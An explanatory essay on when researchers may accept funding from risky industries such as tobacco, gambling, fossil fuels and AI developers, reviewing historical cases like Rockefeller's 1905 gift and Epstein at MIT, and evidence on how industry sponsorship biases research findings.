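# Taking Research Money from a Risky Industry: When It Is Acceptable, and Whether Other Funders Must Be Tried First

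## What is tainted research money, and when is an industry risky?

Tainted money is money that some people think a recipient should refuse because of how the giver made it, who the giver is, or what the giver gains by giving it. Those people may be wrong, so calling a grant tainted in this sense means only that it is disputed. The phrase comes from philanthropy, where the recipients are mostly churches, museums and universities. Researchers face the problem mainly when the money comes from a risky industry, which is a lawful industry whose products cause serious harm or carry a serious risk of it. Tobacco, alcohol, gambling and fossil fuels are familiar examples, and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are a newer one.

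A researcher offered money by a risky industry may ask when, if ever, it is acceptable to take it, and whether they must try other funders first. People who believe other funders must be tried first accept some version of the exhaustion test, a rule that allows researchers to take a risky industry's money only after they have tried everyone else.

Institutions often have no settled answer to either question. In *When tainted money should fund public goods*, Rahwan and Leuker (2023) surveyed 52 professional fundraisers. Half had dealt with a tainted donor, but only about a third worked somewhere with a relevant policy. The sample is small, but the finding fits most of the public scandals, in which institutions seem to have improvised.

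### Four things to object to

People who call money tainted may be objecting to how someone made it, to the person who gives it, to what it will pay for, or to what the giver gets out of it. Often only some of these objections apply to the same money.

*Tainted money and tainted donors* (Moody and Pratt, 2021) distinguishes money tainted by its source from money tainted by the person giving it. Protesters object to the oil company BP's sponsorship of British galleries because of oil. The University of Southern California turned down $5 million for women film-makers from the film producer Harvey Weinstein because he was accused of sexual abuse, not because the money came from film. According to a hostile account in Philanthropy Daily, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig draws a similar line between criminals whose wealth has nothing to do with their crimes, such as Jeffrey Epstein, whose gifts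 embarrassed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and donors whose wealth comes from harmful conduct, such as a cigarette company's foundation. Lessig now thinks universities should refuse both. Because a company has little private conduct to object to, objections to industry money are usually about its source.

How research money is used is a separate matter from where it comes from. Herzog (2025), in *The ethics of collaborations between academia and commercial parties*, describes how Dutch universities argued over money from Shell and other fossil fuel companies, and how Wageningen University tried to distinguish good collaborations from bad ones. Research on green energy might count as good, while research on making gas extraction by fracking more efficient was plainly bad. Someone who cares only about use would accept the first grant and refuse the second, even though the same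 profits could pay for either.

But Herzog also points out that a good project can serve as greenwashing, which may help a company recruit graduates. This is a form of reputation laundering, the use of gifts to look better than one's conduct deserves. Herzog sees a parallel "ethics washing" in company-funded research on the ethics of AI. ALLEA's *Ethical Problems for Research Institutions Collaborating with Commercial Entities* (2025), a statement from the federation of European science academies, lists other possible gains for companies, such as delayed regulation, early access to information, distraction from more controversial activities and the denigration of critics. Giving can also increase sales. *Moral jeopardy, conflicts of interest and the integrity of public health research* (Adams and Gregan, 2024) gives the example of lottery tickets, which people are more likely to buy when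 part of the profit goes to breast cancer research.

A more admirable project can weaken the objection to use while strengthening the objection to gain, because it gives the company more to advertise. Adams and Gregan mention a university that accepts an alcohol company's money for a chair in emergency medicine. Emergency medicine is hard to find fault with, so sponsoring it is very flattering for a drinks company.

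### A past crime, a present harm, a risk

Tainted money also differs in when the harm occurs. Some comes from a past crime, some from a lawful product that is doing harm now, and some from an activity that might do great harm later. Only the last two kinds come from risky industries as defined here, but people apply arguments about one kind to the others, where those arguments do not always hold.

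The victims of a fraud have a better claim to its proceeds than either the donor or the university. That is a strong reason to refuse a donation from those proceeds, or to hand the money over to the victims. It hardly applies to a tobacco company, which sold its cigarettes legally and owns its profits. The objection to tobacco money is that the harm is still going on and the grant may help it to continue. Adams and Gregan explain that addicted customers consume far more than others and increase profits, so producers have a strong reason to fight any law that would cut consumption. Prospect's *Should charities accept money from ethically dubious donors?* (2019) raises the possibility that a donor is trying to make amends. That defence of a tainted gift is weaker while the donor is still selling the product.

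The harm from advanced AI that most worries safety researchers is a catastrophe that has not happened and may never happen, so it has no victims to repay. Nor can anyone say with confidence how much expected harm comes with each dollar of revenue earned by an AI developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models). This makes arguments that start from an injured party much weaker, and arguments from prevention somewhat stronger. Everyone knows how to avoid the harms of smoking, so nobody needs a cigarette company's grant to find out. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and safety research, meaning research intended to reduce the harm a technology may do, could be what prevents a catastrophe. But the same research might also make a dangerous activity look respectable. And a risk can wrong people even if the harm never happens, as a drunk driver wrongs other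 road users on a night when nobody gets hurt.

The classes overlap. Adams and Gregan sort harmful industries into addictive ones (tobacco, alcohol, gambling), "behaviourally challenging" ones such as ultra-processed food and guns, and "contextually damaging" ones such as arms, fossil fuels and nuclear power. AI is not on their list, but its closest match there is probably nuclear power, since much of what people fear from a reactor is an accident that may never happen. AI developers can also face complaints about present harms, for instance to privacy.

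Public opinion seems to reflect some of these differences. In experiments with several thousand members of the US public and 694 professional fundraisers, Rahwan and Leuker found that both groups tended to reject donations from convicted criminals and to accept them from "morally ambiguous" donors, such as the head of a company that some people praise for improving society and others criticize over data privacy. The donors were individuals, so the result may not apply to corporate research grants. The experiments also measured only what people find acceptable, which may differ from what is right.

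One objection to listing risky industries is that no large fortune is clean. On Think Tanks' *The money is never clean* (2025) argues that almost any big donor will fail some ethical test, and that organisations which proudly refuse oil money often take money from big technology companies or hedge-fund billionaires. This is a fair point about where to draw the line, but a weaker reason for not drawing one, because a cigarette maker and a clothing chain differ greatly in how much harm they do.

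### What the support consists of

"Money" is shorthand for several arrangements:

- A gift, which in principle asks for no particular piece of work in return.
- A grant, which pays for a project, often one that the researcher proposed.
- A research contract, under which the company sets the task.
- A paid evaluation, where the company hires outsiders to test its product, for example an AI model before release.
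- A salary, full-time or part-time.
- Support in kind, such as data, computing power or access to a model.

ALLEA adds sponsored professorships, doctoral projects and the naming of buildings. An agreement's label can be misleading. ProMarket describes a "gift" to Saint Louis University that gave the donor final approval over all spending from it, including faculty hiring.

Support in kind can make researchers more dependent on a company than cash does, even though it looks more innocent. ProMarket argues that researchers who rely on a company's data have a reason to treat the company favorably, and that outsiders without the data cannot check the published results. Access to an unreleased AI model creates much the same problems. It also complicates the exhaustion test, because a researcher can look elsewhere for a salary but only the developer can grant access to its model.

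All these arrangements can create a conflict of interest, a situation in which a second interest, such as income, could sway a person's professional judgment. A researcher can have a conflict of interest without ever having distorted a result, because the definition that Adams and Gregan take from the US Institute of Medicine requires only "circumstances that create a risk" of undue influence. Adams and Gregan also count better connections and professional standing as second interests.

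### From Vespasian to the Sacklers

The oldest well-known defence of tainted money appears in Suetonius's *The Life of Vespasian*. When the Roman emperor's son Titus complained about a tax on public toilets, Vespasian held a coin from the first payment to his son's nose and asked whether it smelled. Titus said no. "Yet it comes from urine," Vespasian replied. This defence is usually summarised as *pecunia non olet*, "money does not smell", though the phrase appears in no ancient source, as Imperium Romanum notes. It addresses only the objection to where money comes from, and not the concern that a donor may gain credit by giving it, because Vespasian was collecting a tax.

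Later disputes did involve donors. In 1846 the American abolitionist Frederick Douglass toured Britain demanding that the Free Church of Scotland return slaveholders' donations, a campaign revisited in Saunders-Hastings's *Send Back the Bloodstained Money*. The phrase "tainted money" became widely known through a dispute in March 1905, and Libson's *Faith in Money* (2016) gives the fullest account of it. The American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, which ran the overseas missions of the Congregational churches, announced a gift of $100,000 from John D. Rockefeller. His company, Standard Oil, was notorious, and the journalist Ida Tarbell had just published a long series on how it used collusion, corruption and intimidation to drive out competitors. Within a week a group of ministers had protested. Their most famous ally was Washington Gladden, a pastor from Columbus, Ohio, who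 had written an article called "Tainted Money" ten years before.

James Barton, the Board secretary who had secured the gift, replied that the Board could not interrogate every donor about how he earned his living, and that "money itself can never be evil". Josiah Strong, another well-known reforming minister, answered that no charity could take a pirate's loot. Strong thought Rockefeller had no moral right to his fortune and so had no right to give it away. Most of the protesting pastors, however, agreed with Barton that money as such has no moral value. They objected instead to working with Rockefeller, and to the approval that the public would read into the Board's acceptance.

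The Board's position worsened when it emerged that Barton had asked for the money. A news report had quoted him as calling the gift "unsolicited". Rockefeller's adviser Frederick Gates was furious and demanded a correction, and Barton eventually published the letters. Gladden's protest then came to focus on the fact that the money had been solicited. He put forward a motion against such gifts at the Board's annual meeting in Seattle that September. The Board put forward its own motion, and the meeting set both aside (Conley, 1969, *Shall Ill-Gotten Gains Be Sought for Christian Purposes?*).

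The Board kept the $100,000. When it polled its voting members, 192 approved of its reasons without reservation, 24 rejected them outright and 17 objected mainly to the soliciting. (The Conversation's *How a 1905 debate about tainted Rockefeller money is a reminder* gives a different count, with 25 of 189 siding with Gladden, but he lost by either count.) Barton and Gates had planned on at least $100,000 every year, which would have raised the Board's income by a tenth. But after the protest, in 1906, the Board's executive committee forbade Barton to ask again, for fear of splitting the denomination.

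In the later twentieth century the argument turned to scientific research. Tobacco companies paid for science through bodies such as the Council for Tobacco Research, which the companies' internal documents later tied to efforts to subvert research on smoking. A 1998 legal settlement required these bodies to disband. *Randomised study of the effects of sense of entitlement* notes that American spirits companies had hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton before the tobacco companies did. Alcohol money remained common in research for decades, and health researchers began to raise concerns about it only in the early 1990s. Tobacco is still treated as a special case. *Conflicted and confused?* (Collin, Wright and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the policies that reject tobacco funding with the limited attention paid to funding from the alcohol, gambling and ultra-processed food industries.

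The Sackler gifts raised a different difficulty, because the taint became widely known only after the money had arrived. The family owned Purdue Pharma, maker of the addictive painkiller OxyContin, and gave around £80 million to educational and cultural organisations in the UK alone. Moody and Pratt observe that most people who knew the name knew it from museums. Purdue then faced growing accusations that it had marketed the drug aggressively despite its known dangers and had fuelled the American opioid epidemic. The family denies wrongdoing. The Guggenheim, the Tate and Britain's National Portrait Gallery stopped taking its donations, and other institutions came under pressure to remove its name from their buildings. By then the family had enjoyed years of good publicity, which the museums could not undo. The case is also hard to classify as either crime or lawful harm, since OxyContin was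 a legal medicine and the accusation concerned how the company sold it.

### Results, and other reasons

Arguments about such money rest on two kinds of reason. Consequentialist reasons are based only on how the results of accepting the money differ from the counterfactual, which is what would have happened otherwise. If a researcher refuses a betting company's offer to fund a study of teenage gambling, the money might go to a weaker study or into advertising, or somebody else might run the same study. An anonymous letter-writer made this kind of argument in 1905, saying it was better for the missionaries to have Rockefeller's money than for him to keep it for something worse. Consequentialist reasons can also favour refusal, because accepting the money may lead to greenwashing or a loss of public trust in science.

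A non-consequentialist ground is a reason for or against an act that does not depend only on how good its results are. Gladden appealed to one in writing that good done "by lowering our ethical standards might better be left undone". He also argued from consequences, warning that the gift would earn the churches the contempt of millions. Two non-consequentialist grounds come up often. Complicity is sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. Integrity is acting in keeping with the commitments that make up one's own moral life. It is different from "research integrity", the term that ALLEA and others use for honest and reliable scientific work.

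Suppose a doctor who has spent thirty years treating lung cancer turns down a cigarette company's grant, knowing that an equally good colleague will take it and run the identical study. If the consequences are the same either way, a consequentialist has no reason to favor the refusal. Many people would still think it reasonable, even admirable, but they need a reason other than its consequences.

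The exhaustion test, which asks whether a researcher must try other funders first, depends on the moral view applied. If results are all that matter, the researcher has reason to keep searching only as long as the likely gain justifies the time. If taking the money is a wrong that only necessity can excuse, the researcher has to find out whether it is necessary.

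## Does industry money distort research?

Sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than other studies do. Researchers call this the funding effect, and most of what they know about it comes from medicine, where many trials with different funders address nearly the same question.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the latest review of the subject for Cochrane, an international organisation that summarises medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It reports the differences as risk ratios, where 1.27 means that something happened 27% more often in the sponsored studies.

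| What Lundh and colleagues compared | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

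The efficacy figure is the most reliable, though Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence for it as only moderate in quality. The harms figure is close to useless because its range runs from a third fewer favourable findings to almost three times as many. Sponsored researchers were also less likely to draw conclusions that matched their results, so some of the bias probably enters during the write-up.

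It is unclear where the rest comes from. Sponsored studies did no worse on most of the standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they reported outcomes selectively. They did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks do not detect.

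The same puzzle appears in an earlier review from 2003, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*. Sponsored studies had about four times the odds of favouring the sponsor, yet none of the 13 studies that examined methods found industry-funded research to be of poorer quality. (Fourfold odds sound much worse than a risk ratio of 1.27, but the two measures differ. If half of independent studies favoured a drug, fourfold odds would mean that 80% of sponsored ones did, which is a risk ratio of 1.6.)

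### The same drugs under different funders

All of these numbers could be correct even if the money biased nothing. Companies pay to test drugs they expect to work, and they may often be right. To rule this out, researchers have to compare trials that differ as little as possible except in who paid for them.

Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, did this by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of trials on one question. Across 2,725 trials, the commercially funded ones did not report significantly larger benefits. The summary ratio was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.06), where a value below 1 means exaggeration. But in a separate analysis of studies that examined whether the funder could influence the trial, trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated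 benefits by about 12%. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, but they still ask for confirmation.

A larger project by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues may do so. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* describes its database of 4,936 trials. The preliminary estimate, from about a fifth of the data, is 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), a modest exaggeration of intervention effects in commercially funded trials.

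Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found a much bigger effect by looking at who had a stake in which drug. Oostrom used 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics to compare results for the same pair of drugs under different funders. Wyeth, for example, made the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the drugs or placebo tested beside it, when its own maker or marketer was involved.

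These results conflict less than they appear to. "Commercial funding" can include a trial paid for by a rival that wants the drug to do badly, so opposite interests may cancel out in the average. Oostrom found an effect of 39% among drug pairs that included trials with no company involved, and 83% when comparing only trials that companies had funded. Psychiatric trials also rely on an observer's rating of the patient, so the effect could be smaller in trials whose outcomes depend less on judgment.

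### The Council for Tobacco Research

Trial statistics cannot show what a sponsor intended. The evidence on tobacco is better because lawsuits in the 1990s made the companies' own documents public.

Tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, after articles linking cigarettes to cancer alarmed the public, and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. A respected geneticist, C. C. Little, ran it, and its stated purpose was to support independent scientists. Although the industry's internal research had already linked smoking to disease, the Committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that promoted favourable studies and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts this history, drawing on the work of the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

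*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares big technology companies with big tobacco companies, collects what historians have learned about the grants. Lawyers decided what to fund more often than scientists did. They turned down proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or smoking is dangerous. Instead, they looked for work that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds, or moved money into basic cancer science that left cigarettes out. In 1986 the Council boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers, but most of its money had gone to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco.

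Much of that research was good, as Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge, and its quality made it more useful to the companies. In a 1990 liability trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received Council grants. A biochemist at one of these institutions might have done flawless work on cell division and still have helped a cigarette company defend itself in court.

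Tobacco is an extreme case because the companies knew the truth and organised to obscure it. Assuming the same of every sponsor would be unfair, but most of the tobacco companies' methods can skew research even when nobody intends it.

### How the skew gets in

The easiest way for a sponsor to influence research is to choose the question. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) uses the term "industrial distraction" for real and even important research that misleads people about a product's harms by drawing attention to other causes. The other cause is often the customer. Cowlishaw and Thomas (2018), in *Industry interests in gambling research*, worry about this in Britain, where an industry-sponsored organisation was the main commissioner of gambling research for the government. They object even to the phrase "problem gambling", because it supports the industry's message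 that only a few people come to harm. A funder who paid only for studies of problem gamblers could get excellent research but learn very little about slot machines.

Companies can also influence results through study design. Oostrom found that they tend to test their drugs against weaker competitors. The choice of patients can matter as much. In 1996 a review without industry sponsorship found that the herb St John's wort helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found no benefit in major depression. Critics replied that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest advocates did not expect it to work for them. Both findings could be true, and a doctor who read only one of them would be misinformed.

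In Oostrom's data, though, design explains little of the sponsorship effect when trials test the same drugs. Differences in dose, length, patients' age and other recorded features accounted for about 4% of the effect, with a wide margin of error. Unpublished results accounted for much more. Adding each of the 77 unpublished trials in the data once reduced the effect by a fifth. If three more trials had disappeared for every one in the sample, the effect would fall by about 90%. Oostrom says this calculation is rough and has large errors, but it fits with the effect shrinking after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

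Withholding results works so well because small studies often mislead by chance. Suppose a new treatment succeeds 55% of the time and the old one 50%. A company that wants the old one to look better runs 100 studies of the new treatment, with ten patients in each. By chance alone, about 26 of those studies will record fewer than five successes. The company publishes those 26 and withholds the rest. The published results are all genuine, but together they make the new treatment look worse. If the company had put all 1,000 patients into a single study, the chance of a misleading result would have been less than one in a thousand. Likewise, in computer simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, a sponsor with a fixed budget always did best by splitting it among the smallest possible studies.

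Their simulations also cover a sponsor who funds no research. Scientists test two treatments, share their results and revise their beliefs using the rules of probability. Policy makers listen to some of the scientists and also to the sponsor, a propagandist who passes on only genuine results that favour the worse treatment. In many runs, the scientists correctly identified the better treatment while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Large studies and large differences between the treatments gave some protection. Adding more scientists often did not help, because it gave the propagandist more results to choose from that favoured the worse treatment by chance.

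This is a model, so it shows what could happen more than what did. Still, it implies that refusing a company's grants may not keep researchers out of its publicity, since the company can quote their work without funding it.

### Choosing people who already agree

A sponsor can also distort research by choosing which scientists to fund, without interfering in their work. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more hopeful and measured whether the drugs made heartbeats regular, which took days or weeks.

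Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick method. These researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels, and their method became standard, even among researchers without industry money. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled the contracts. Deaths were finally counted in a large trial, which showed that the drugs increased them. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

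Morganroth's views did not change after the funding began. Industry-funded researchers also helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner think the companies did not need to corrupt anyone, because they could find researchers who sincerely held convenient views and make them more productive.

Holman and Bruner's model isolates this process. Twenty simulated researchers compare a drug that succeeds 45% of the time with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher's method has its own bias for or against the drug. A company pays for extra experiments by anyone whose method favors the drug by more than three percentage points. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of someone already there, most likely someone productive. By design, the money doesn't affect what any researcher believes or chooses to test. Funding still made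 the group less likely to reach the truth, and more funding made the effect larger. When every researcher used the same method, the effect disappeared because the company had no methods to choose between.

In a simplified version with round numbers, twenty labs test a drug. Of every 100 patients who go without it, 50 recover. The drug lowers this to 45, but the labs disagree about how to measure recovery, and neither method is quite right. Ten labs use a quick test that counts 54 recoveries per 100 patients on the drug. The other ten use a slow test that counts 36. Each lab can afford to treat 100 patients with the drug. Then a company offers every quick-test lab the money to treat 200 more.

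| Stage | Quick-test labs | Slow-test labs | Patients on the drug | Recorded recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 10 labs, 100 patients each | 10 labs, 100 patients each | 2,000 | 45.0% |
| Company funds the quick-test labs | 10 labs, 300 patients each | 10 labs, 100 patients each | 4,000 | 49.5% |
| One generation later | 15 labs, 300 patients each | 5 labs, 100 patients each | 5,000 | 52.2% |

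Training causes the change in the last row. Quick-test labs treat 3,000 of the 4,000 patients, so under the model's assumptions they train three-quarters of the next generation, or 15 of 20 labs. By then, a careful reader who averaged every published study would wrongly conclude that the drug is better than no treatment, even though nobody has invented, hidden or slanted a result.

The obvious weakness of the original model is that the company knows in advance whose method will suit it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, point out that no real company could know this. In their version, the company has to learn from each round of results, and the company still leads the researchers away from the truth.

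More surprisingly, Holman and Bruner find that adding an independent funder can make the distortion worse. If a public agency rewards the most productive researchers, it will tend to reward those whom the company has already made productive. The problem should be smaller where someone enforces common methods. Beyermann (2025) argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that rules on market access limit industry's power to bend drug research by limiting the variety of methods. AI safety research has no comparable regulator and uses a great variety of methods, so by this argument it should be more exposed than drug research.

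### Counting ties in AI research

The evidence on AI research is much thinner than the evidence on drug research, and most of it concerns which researchers have ties to companies or what topics researchers study.

In 2020 Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 research professors of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for ties to big technology companies. They found that 77 had at some time received a grant or award from one, 72 apparently had not, and 118 had published too little information to tell. When they also counted doctoral funding, internships and past jobs, 125 had a tie, 23 had none and 119 remained unknown. Of the 49 who had published on the ethics or fairness of AI, 32 had a tie, one had none and 16 were unknown.

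People often repeat the count in a stronger form than it supports. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reproduces a chart from Abdalla and Abdalla's study under a caption about the "large majority" of computer science faculty. The 125 professors are 84% of those whose ties were known but only 47% of the total, and all worked at four elite departments. An internship taken 20 years earlier counted as much as a current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they cannot generalise to all academics and say they do not mean to question anyone's integrity. They counted opportunities for influence and did not measure whether anyone's findings changed.

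Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a language model to help select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI. The larger set was published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies concentrated on aligning models with their developers' intentions and on testing them before release. Work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

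Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for high-risk topics that arise once people are using a product, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers dealt with any of them, which the researchers call severe neglect, but the figure for universities was just 6%.

The difference comes from a few topics. Misinformation appears in about 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers, and medicine appears in 0.6% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers. Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour appear in roughly 0.4% of each. The companies did about twice as much work as the universities, in proportion to their output, on hallucinations and coding errors, which are plainly a commercial problem. They also devoted more of their research to safety and reliability overall, 16% against 12%.

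Some of this gap looks like the result of commercial interest, but some may have other causes. Several of the universities have medical schools, and keyword searches miss papers that use other words. A more serious limitation for the question of grants is that Strauss and colleagues compared authors by employer, so a professor with a company grant counts as a university author. If such grants do steer research, the true gap between company-backed and independent work could be wider than the one they found.

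Even if companies and universities studied identical topics, companies could have more influence because their papers reach more readers. Strauss and colleagues count an average of 78 citations for a company paper and 22 for a university one. In Holman and Bruner's model, productive researchers pass on their methods, and frequent citation could plausibly spread methods too.

### Is the money to blame?

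A correlation between funding and findings can arise without anyone being influenced. Oostrom confirms that companies choose to test more effective drugs, so part of the raw gap between sponsored and other trials reflects good judgement. The sponsorship effect is the gap that remained after Oostrom compared results for the same drug across sponsored and other trials. A researcher's existing views can also attract funding, as Morganroth's did. In that case the money didn't buy the researcher's views, but the literature is still distorted.

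Money from other sources isn't neutral either, since charities have causes and governments have priorities. Three foundations funded Strauss and colleagues, who work for a project that promotes disclosure by AI companies and who recommend more of it. That match is no reason to dismiss them, but a critic who discounted every company-funded paper for a similar match would have to explain why this case is different. Strauss and colleagues also trace the companies' research priorities partly to a philosophy concerned with existential risk, which they believe spread to universities too. If they are right, conviction explains some of what people attribute to profit. Industry can also influence public funding. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, two tobacco companies worked with politicians to bar federal funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed them.

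Still, a funder can steer research without needing a particular answer. A health agency that funds work on depression cares about depression, but it seldom gains when one brand beats another. Oostrom's comparison between rival companies is the best evidence that a stake in the answer matters, because the effect was greatest where both sides had something to sell. Companies seem to accept this when someone else is paying. Google once questioned a watchdog group's criticism of it because Oracle, a competitor, was funding the group.

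Industry money also has benefits. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, who found that academics with industry funding publish more and can examine more novel topics. This is good for the researcher and often for science. But in Holman and Bruner's model, the extra productivity also helps spread methods that suit the funder.

### What follows for one grant

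Averages are weak evidence about a particular study. If bias explained the entire gap in the Cochrane review, it would account for about a fifth of the favourable efficacy results in sponsored studies (0.27 divided by 1.27). That is reason to read sponsored studies more warily, but far too little reason to presume that any one of them is wrong.

The terms of the grant probably matter more than who the sponsor is. Nejstgaard and colleagues found exaggerated results where the funder could influence the trial, but not in the studies that looked at commercial funding as such. A researcher who controls the design and is free to publish is therefore in a better position than the overall figures suggest. Many institutional safeguards are based on this reasoning.

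The risk of distortion also depends on what is being studied. Drug trials test the sponsor's own product, and their closest counterpart in AI is a paid evaluation of a developer's model. A grant to study how neural networks store information is less like a drug trial, because the developer may not need any particular answer. Such a grant is more likely to distort which questions get funded and who gets to study them than what the researchers find. Neither Abdalla and Abdalla nor Strauss and colleagues tested whether a developer's grant changes what a researcher finds.

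Researchers often say that they would have reached the same conclusions without the money, and they may well be right. Morganroth could have said so truthfully, as could everyone in the example of the twenty labs. One lab's refusal would not have achieved much either. If a single quick-test lab had turned down the company, the recorded recovery rate would have been 49.3% instead of 49.5%, and if the company had then given the money to another quick-test lab, the rate would have stayed at 49.5%. Giving the same grant to a slow-test lab would have lowered the rate to 48.9%, closer to the truth, but the company had no reason to do that.

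## What is the case for taking the money?

Refusing a grant can also harm the people the research would have helped. If nobody studies teenage gambling, some teenagers may be worse off, even if bookmakers would have paid for the whole study. Defenders of industry money start from this point and make four main arguments: that the money does more good in research than with the donor, that those who cause a harm should pay to reduce it, that refusing changes nothing because somebody else will accept, and that vetting donors implies approval of those who pass.

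### Better spent on research

The argument from good use has three premises:

1. The research would do good.
2. If the researcher refuses, the giver will keep the money or spend it on something worse.
3. Accepting does no harm large enough to cancel the good.

If all three claims are true, the researcher should accept the money. Researchers can usually defend the claim that their work does good. It is harder to know what a company would do with the money after a refusal, since it might spend it on advertising or give it to a children's hospital. But most of the disagreement is about the harm of accepting, especially what the company gets in return.

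A simple formula puts the argument and this objection together:

Gain from accepting = (value of the project × chance that nobody else would fund it) − (harm from the reputation the giver buys + loss of independence)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a project is worth 100 and that taking the company's money would do 35 in harm, 25 to the researcher's reputation and 10 to their independence. If the chance of other funding is 40%, there is a 60% chance that nobody else would pay. The expected gain from accepting is then 60 − 35 = 25, so the researcher should accept. If the chance of other funding is 80%, the expected gain is 20 − 35 = −15, so the researcher should refuse the same company's money for the same project. The expected gain is zero when the chance of other funding is 65%.

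The harm from improving the giver's reputation has to be measured by its effect on other people, which may be very different from what the giver would pay for the improvement. A distiller might pay a fortune for friendlier newspaper coverage that changes nothing else. But a small grant that helps delay a law on alcohol advertising could do harm far greater than the grant's value. How much independence researchers lose depends mostly on the terms of the grant.

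The formula ignores what happens to money that isn't spent on the project. If the company pays, the other funder can spend its money on something else. Suppose its next-best project is worth 50. In the 80% case, accepting now also brings an 80% chance of that 50, which is worth 40, so the total rises from −15 to 25. A researcher therefore has more reason to accept than the formula suggests if the other likely funder has many good projects it cannot afford. The case for accepting is also stronger if the company would otherwise spend its money lobbying against limits on betting, and weaker if it would give the money to the hospital.

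### Epstein at MIT

Under the formula, taking the money secretly would seem to improve the result, because the giver gains no reputation from it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried this with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution.

*Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) is by lawyers whom MIT's governing body hired to investigate. It records ten gifts from Epstein to MIT between 2002 and 2017, worth $850,000 in total. All but the first $100,000 came after his conviction. Of the later money, $525,000 went to the Media Lab, a research laboratory then directed by Joi Ito. Some of the people Ito consulted had made the argument from good use, telling him that society is better off if money from "bad" sources goes to good purposes.

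In 2013, three MIT vice presidents learned of Epstein's criminal record and his first gift to the Media Lab. MIT had no policy on controversial donors, so they improvised a compromise that let the Media Lab take the money as long as the gifts stayed fairly small and nobody publicised them. They hoped these conditions would keep Epstein from whitewashing his reputation or gaining influence. Braceras and colleagues concluded that the three had acted in good faith and gained nothing personally.

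The compromise failed. MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein* reports that Epstein repeatedly ignored the ban on publicity, and ProMarket's *The Epstein Report* adds that he took credit in press releases for gifts that were supposed to be anonymous. In 2014 he also claimed to have arranged $2 million for the Media Lab from Bill Gates and $5 million from the investor Leon Black. The investigators found no evidence for this, and Gates's representatives deny it.

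The secrecy did not prevent influence either. Braceras and colleagues found that $300,000 of Epstein's money supported the work of a researcher he had introduced to Ito, and that the Media Lab hired this researcher largely because Epstein subsidised the cost. Epstein also visited the campus at least nine times without the vice presidents' knowledge. Someone still has to court an anonymous donor, so the people with most reason to please Epstein knew who he was. The secrecy mainly kept his identity from everyone else, including people who might have objected. Some employees did know and tried unsuccessfully to warn MIT's leaders.

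After the press reported the gifts in 2019, Ito resigned. MIT promised to give $850,000, the full amount of Epstein's gifts, to charities for survivors of sexual abuse. MIT therefore ended up with no net income from him, and it went through a scandal and a four-month investigation. People in the laboratory also learned where some of their funding had come from.

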